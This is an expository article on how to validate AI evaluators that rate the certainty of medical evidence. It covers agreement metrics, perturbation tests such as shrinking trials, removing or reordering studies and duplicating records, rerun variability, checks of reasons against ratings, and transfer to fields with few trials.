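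To score an evaluator against response sets, a developer could count a label as acceptable if at least half the raters marked it. A definite verdict is then an overcommitment only if the acceptable labels include "uncertain effect", "conflicting evidence" or "insufficient data" but not that verdict. If raters marked two labels on every hard case, any evaluator could pass, so they should give a reason for each extra label. The developer should also report how many results have more than one acceptable label, and give separate error rates for results with only one.

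### Agreement that looks as good as a human's

Developers often argue that an evaluator is good enough if it agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) shows how this can mislead. In that study, a language model judge used four categories to classify what happened to a chatbot's claim after a user objected to it. The judge's kappa with a human annotator was 0.52, and the kappa between two human annotators was 0.54. The researchers suggest that much of the difficulty therefore lies in the fine distinctions between categories. But on the items where both humans agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, so it was failing on cases that people found clear. Agreement rose to 85.2% when the researchers merged the four categories into two. Merging "uncertain effect" with "little or no effect" would similarly make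 an evaluator of evidence look better than it is.

An evaluator's score should also be interpreted with care when it is higher than the experts'. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared an automated grader with three physicians on 1,296 judgements about whether an answer met a specific criterion. Against the physicians' majority vote, the grader scored 0.930 on macro-F1, which averages F1 over the possible verdicts. Individual physicians averaged 0.904, but each was scored against the other two instead, with a fourth physician breaking ties. On whether an answer had applied evidence correctly to the patient, the grader's kappa fell to 0.70, while the physicians' ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. Zhao and colleagues decline to call the grader better, because this part of the task was ambiguous for everyone.

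Language models are a poor substitute for people when it comes to finding disputed items. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested models on pairs of sentences in which one sentence was labeled acceptable. Models that had to choose between the sentences nearly always chose the labeled one. They found 9% to 20% of the pairs on which native speakers did not support the label, whereas a single human judge found 47%. Models that check an answer key for evidence ratings may similarly approve labels that experts would dispute.

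### Changing the evidence to see whether the report changes

Some checks need almost no expert labels, because the developer changes the evidence and knows how that should affect the report. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) describes the general principle that an assessment should change when evidence is omitted or contradicted, but not when text is paraphrased, reordered or padded with irrelevant material.

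The most useful check for overcommitment is to widen a confidence interval. Case A's estimate is 1 fewer admission per 1,000, and the minimal important difference (MID) is 20. The developer keeps both fixed and shrinks the trial:

| People per group | 95% interval per 1,000 | Correct report |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000 | 8 fewer to 6 more | Little or no effect |
| 3,000 | 16 fewer to 14 more | Little or no effect |
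| 1,000 | 27 fewer to 25 more | Uncertain effect |
| 200 | 60 fewer to 58 more | Uncertain effect |

None of these results is statistically significant, so an evaluator that relies on significance will answer "no effect" in every row. One that discounts any trial that looks small may switch too early, at 3,000. The developer must change the numbers of patients and events along with the interval, or the evaluator may react to the inconsistency between them instead.

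Case D allows a similar check on conflicting evidence. The evaluator should report "conflicting evidence" when it has both trials, a benefit when the trial that found 35 more admissions is removed, and a harm when the other trial is removed. An evaluator that reports a benefit in the first two versions is probably ignoring the unfavourable trial. One that reports a conflict in all three may be reacting to the wording of the question.

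Testing the evaluator without any of the evidence is also worthwhile, because a correct verdict doesn't prove that it used the studies. When the smaller judge tested by Pavlíček and colleagues saw only irrelevant passages, it still gave a verdict on 43 claims. Of those verdicts, 27 matched the answer key and 33 were the same as the ones it had given with the real evidence. An ordinary accuracy test would have counted the 27 as successes. The judge may have remembered the claims or guessed from their wording. Giving the treatment an invented name would make it harder to rely on memory.

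An AI evaluator's judgment often changes when the same studies are reordered, though it shouldn't. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models up to 16 experimental results from biology and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Of the three models they trained, the most accurate, a classifier, also had the largest order effect. Its bias towards earlier evidence was equivalent to multiplying the odds by about 1.26, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 56%.

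Igoe and colleagues also paired a supporting result with a refuting one. If the two results are independent evidence, their combined effect on the log odds should equal the sum of their separate effects. An untrained Qwen model's odds differed from the expected value by a factor of 5.7, and the classifier's by a factor of 2.6. The other two trained models, which had learned by reinforcement learning to state a probability in words, were off by a factor of less than 1.26. An evaluator can do well on average and still handle conflicting results inconsistently, so developers need to test how it combines them.

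Including the same study more than once shouldn't change the report either. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) compared answers based on three records with answers based on six that included repeated copies. In all eight combinations of model and subject, the difference was too large to treat the answers as equivalent. Medical evaluators should be tested on a harder version, in which a second report describes the same trial in different words, because Krishna and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 counted such reports as independent support.

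Before attributing a different label to any of these changes, the developer should run the evaluator several times on unchanged evidence. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) had 12 judges rate the same chatbot answer ten times. Even the most consistent judge gave its most common rating only 70% to 80% of the time. If an evaluator changes its label in 20% of reruns on unchanged evidence, a 22% rate after reordering is very weak evidence that reordering had an effect. Sampling settings affect the rerun rate, so the test should use the same settings as the finished system.

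A program should compare the evaluator's labels before and after each change. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) concerns a prompt meant to stop clinical models from giving confident answers on insufficient or contradictory evidence. As its title indicates, the measured safety gain depended on which judge scored the answers. Using a second language model to compare the evaluator's labels would introduce the same problem.

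### Comparing the reasons with the rating

An evaluator's stated reasons can contradict its own rating. In Xu's study, judges often picked a side after listing evidence against it. For GRADE ratings, a program can check whether the levels deducted account for the final certainty rating, and whether a stated concern about imprecision is consistent with the confidence interval and the minimal important difference (MID).

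An evaluator can pass these checks even if its stated reasons didn't lead to its rating. To test whether they did, the developer can edit a trial report to remove a flaw the evaluator cited. Suppose the evaluator lowered its certainty rating by one level because the staff assessing pain knew who had received the treatment. If the edited report says they didn't know, the rating should rise by one level. If the evaluator keeps the same rating and raises a new objection, readers can't rely on its reasons.

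The probability a model assigns to its verdict word is a poor measure of its uncertainty. Xu examined this in gpt-oss-120b, which wrote its reasoning before its verdict. The chosen verdict never had a probability below 0.99998. In all 57 cases where the model picked a side on a conflicting claim, "conflicting" was missing from the 20 most likely words for the verdict. The reasoning had already settled the answer. Developers who want to measure an evaluator's confidence should use another method, such as repeated runs, and check the results against labelled cases.

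### Fields with few trials

No one seems to have directly tested whether an evaluator trained on GRADE ratings of medical trials can rate evidence in education, nutrition or environmental policy. The closest evidence comes from transfers between more similar fields, and it suggests that some of the skill carries over.

Igoe and colleagues trained their classifier on two of three areas of biology and tested it on the third. It kept 26% to 70% of the performance of the version trained on all three, depending on the area left out. Its probabilities stayed reasonably well calibrated, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. The calibration may not hold in other fields, because exactly half the hypotheses in each area were true. In a field where most claims are false, the model's probabilities would probably be too high.

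Thresholds carry over to new data less well than rankings. *Beyond Agreement* (2026) describes a system that scores biomedical terms proposed by a panel of models. On a dataset left out of training, the system still ranked good candidates above bad ones better than a vote count did. But with thresholds chosen to make 95% of the accepted terms correct, only about 90% were. Reusing a recalibration from one field in another is also risky. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) audits 448 such transfers across eight judges and eight subject areas, and warns against using the difference in a judge's accuracy between two fields to decide whether a recalibration is safe to reuse.

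The evaluator's arithmetic should transfer best. Comparing an interval with an MID works the same way for test scores as for hospital admissions, if someone supplies an MID for the scores. Judging bias will probably transfer worst. In a drug trial, it mostly means checking for missing patients or unblinded staff. In a study of diet, it requires knowledge of how people who eat a lot of fish differ from people who don't, which the evaluator would not have learned from drug trials.

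Fields with few trials also make a bad evaluator look good. GRADE starts non-randomised studies at low certainty, so experts who follow it may rate 90 of 100 findings in such a field low or very low. An evaluator that simply marks down anything that isn't a trial would then agree with them about 90% of the time on whether certainty is low. The test must include findings firmly established by observational studies, such as the link between babies' sleeping position and sudden infant death, with recall on those reported separately. Experts from the field should label these findings using response sets, since the experts may reject GRADE's starting levels for good reasons.

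A developer who can't afford such a test could still use the evaluator in the new field to extract estimates, compare them with the MID and list possible flaws, while a person rates the certainty.
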